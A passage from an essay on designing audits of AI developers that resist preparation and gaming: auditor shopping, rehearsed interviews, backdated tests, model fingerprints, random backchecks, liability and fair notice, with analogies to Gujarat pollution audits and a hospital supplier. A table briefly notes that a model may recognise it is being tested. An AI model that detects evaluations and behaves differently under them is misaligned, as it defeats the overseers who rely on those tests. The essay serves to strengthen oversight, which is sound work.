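Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, because a bare judgement gives outsiders no way to tell whether an evaluator did good work. If evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Publishing these explanations could therefore discourage auditor shopping even where companies still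 choose their auditors.

Cotra also questions whether auditing is the right model for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about that risk are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring it. She would rather have outside investigators come up with hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. Developers can't easily prepare for questions that haven't been written yet, but this approach gives regulators no clear rule to enforce.

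Comparing several companies at once also makes a verdict more informative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. None of them could pick a month that favored it, although a company that knows the dates can still take extra care during that period.

### Disclosure, staff reports and liability

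The hospital could ask suppliers to disclose which consultant or platform helped them prepare, which documents it wrote and whether it also carried out the internal audit. This addresses one reason to worry about preparation, which is that outsiders can't see how much of it a company has used.

In practice, the disclosure would favour large companies. A supplier with nine engineers would have to name its consultant, while a frontier developer with forty people preparing for the audit could truthfully report no outside help. Knowing that a consultant wrote the incident procedure also wouldn't help the hospital judge whether the engineers follow it. The hospital might learn more from the dates when each procedure was written and first used. If most of the procedures were written in the month before the audit and nobody has used them since, the hospital could reasonably suspect that they were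 written for the audit. These dates would be easy to collect, though a company could invent them.

Employees usually know whether a procedure is followed in practice, but they may be reluctant to say so at work, so Boiral held his interviews about ISO 9000 away from the workplace. An auditor who meets engineers in a conference room, with the quality manager next door, faces the same reluctance. A confidential way to contact the auditor would make rehearsal and fabrication riskier, because hiding them would require everyone who knew to keep quiet.

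The channel would work better at a large company, because at a firm with nine engineers the manager could probably guess who had complained. Even at a frontier developer, staff may own shares that would lose value if the audit report were bad, and an employee may hesitate to confide in an evaluator who uses a computer supplied by the company. Some complaints will come from people with a grudge, so the auditor has to treat complaints as leads and look for records that confirm them.

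If auditors were liable to the people who relied on their reports, a lenient audit could cost them far more than one client's fees. But Gujarat's auditors already faced the loss of their certification, and 29% of audits still contained false readings. A penalty deters little if nobody is likely to discover the offence. Auditors also can't pay more than they own. If an audit firm with assets of $50 million approves a model that causes $5 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most 1% of their losses from the firm.

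Too much liability could make audits worse, because auditors may stick to checks they can defend in court, such as whether a signed procedure exists, and avoid giving an opinion on anything uncertain. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting good-faith auditors from some legal risks, provided the auditors follow established best practice and the protection creates no gap in liability.

An insurer that covers the developer has a more direct interest in a strict audit, because it pays for failures. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies and, when buying from frontier developers, to require explicit coverage of those risks. Relying on insurers works best for ordinary errors, because an insurer with 400 suppliers like the hospital's will see claims every year and can learn which audits predict them. It can't learn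 this about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and the first one might leave it unable to pay.

### An audit of one rule

Suppose a frontier developer requires itself to test every model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before releasing it. A conventional auditor might read the rule, look at the test report for a recent release and interview the head of safety. The developer could prepare for this by producing one excellent test report and spending an afternoon rehearsing the interview.

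A stricter audit could combine several of the designs above. Each part makes a different kind of preparation harder:

| Part of the audit | Preparation it makes harder | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a levy on developers | Auditor shopping | Too few auditors without conflicts |
| The auditor defines "release" to include early customers and use by employees | Narrowing the scope | Disputes about small updates |
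| The auditor takes the list of releases from deployment logs and customers' accounts | Leaving out awkward cases | Systems that keep no logs |
| The developer lodges a dated digital fingerprint of each tested model with an outsider | Backdating tests, or testing one version and releasing another | The tests may be poor |
| The auditor sees every test run and repeats some on the released model with new questions | Training on the questions, or reporting only the best attempt | The model may recognise the test |
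| The auditor picks engineers to interview on the day and checks their answers against messages | Rehearsal | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
| A second team repeats part of the audit unannounced | Leniency or invention by the auditor | Cost, and more people with access to secrets |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anybody alters them. If the developer filed a code on 3 May and the model it released on 10 May has the same one, the model existed by 3 May and nobody changed it before release. Test reports filed with the code would show that the tests came before the release. The arrangement has to be in place before the first release, because a developer can't prove afterwards what it tested beforehand.

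The auditor should compare the test and release dates for every release. Suppose the developer made 12 releases in a year and didn't test two of them in time. An auditor who picked four at random would have a 42% chance of missing both. An ISO auditor who faces thousands of incident records has to accept some risk of missing problems, but comparing 12 pairs of dates should take less than a day. The auditor can limit slower work, such as repeating tests, to a few releases that the developer doesn't learn about in advance.

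The audit report should then describe what happened. It might state that the developer tested 10 of the 12 releases before putting them out, and tested the other two a few days afterward because it considered them minor updates. Customers could then judge whether the late tests matter to them, whereas a pass or fail alone would hide or exaggerate the problem. The finding would no longer be current after the next release unless the auditor checked that one too.

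A developer could pass all of these checks and still be dangerous. The rule requires only that tests come first, so the developer could finish them, see terrible results and release the model an hour later. A more suspicious auditor wouldn't solve this, because the rule requires a procedure, not a safe outcome. The auditor can ask which results would have stopped the release, and whether anyone wrote that down before the tests began. If the developer can't name any such result, the auditor should report that alongside the dates.

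### Fair notice

Many of these designs keep something from the company, and one objection is that people should know the rules by which others will judge them. A supplier that loses a contract because of a criterion it had never heard of has a legitimate complaint. Secret criteria also give the auditor room for favouritism. Companies also learn from published standards. Many write their first incident procedure because a standard requires one, and small suppliers without experts need that guidance most.

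The Gujarat experiment suggests how to keep most of these benefits. Plants knew the legal limits, which pollutants the auditor would measure and how. They could also know that one reading in five would be subject to a backcheck, but they didn't know which readings the engineers would repeat or when. This secrecy was fair, since a plant that met the limits every day had no reason to worry about when the engineers came. Schools similarly publish the curriculum but keep the exam questions secret.

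Even a fair published limit can lead to manipulation, as the many readings just below it show. Publishing the limit was still right, because a plant can't aim for a standard it doesn't know, and the remedy for manipulation was to check the readings.

Giving developers fair notice is harder where the standard is unsettled, as it is for the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor who is free to set criteria may judge two developers differently for no good reason. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. Publishing the auditor's criteria and reasoning after each audit would also help. Cotra thinks developers will learn which safety practices work at other companies through this kind of openness, since they find it socially and legally difficult to share such details privately.

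The next developer will then use the last audit report to prepare. Some of that preparation will be remediation, because a developer that reads why a competitor's monitoring failed may fix its own. The preparation will also make the old test questions useless, so auditors will need funding to keep writing new ones.

Giving suppliers fair notice is relatively simple for the hospital. It can announce that it will accept at most two invented medications per thousand letters, explain exactly what counts as invented, and say that a pharmacist will check 50 letters a week, withholding only which 50.
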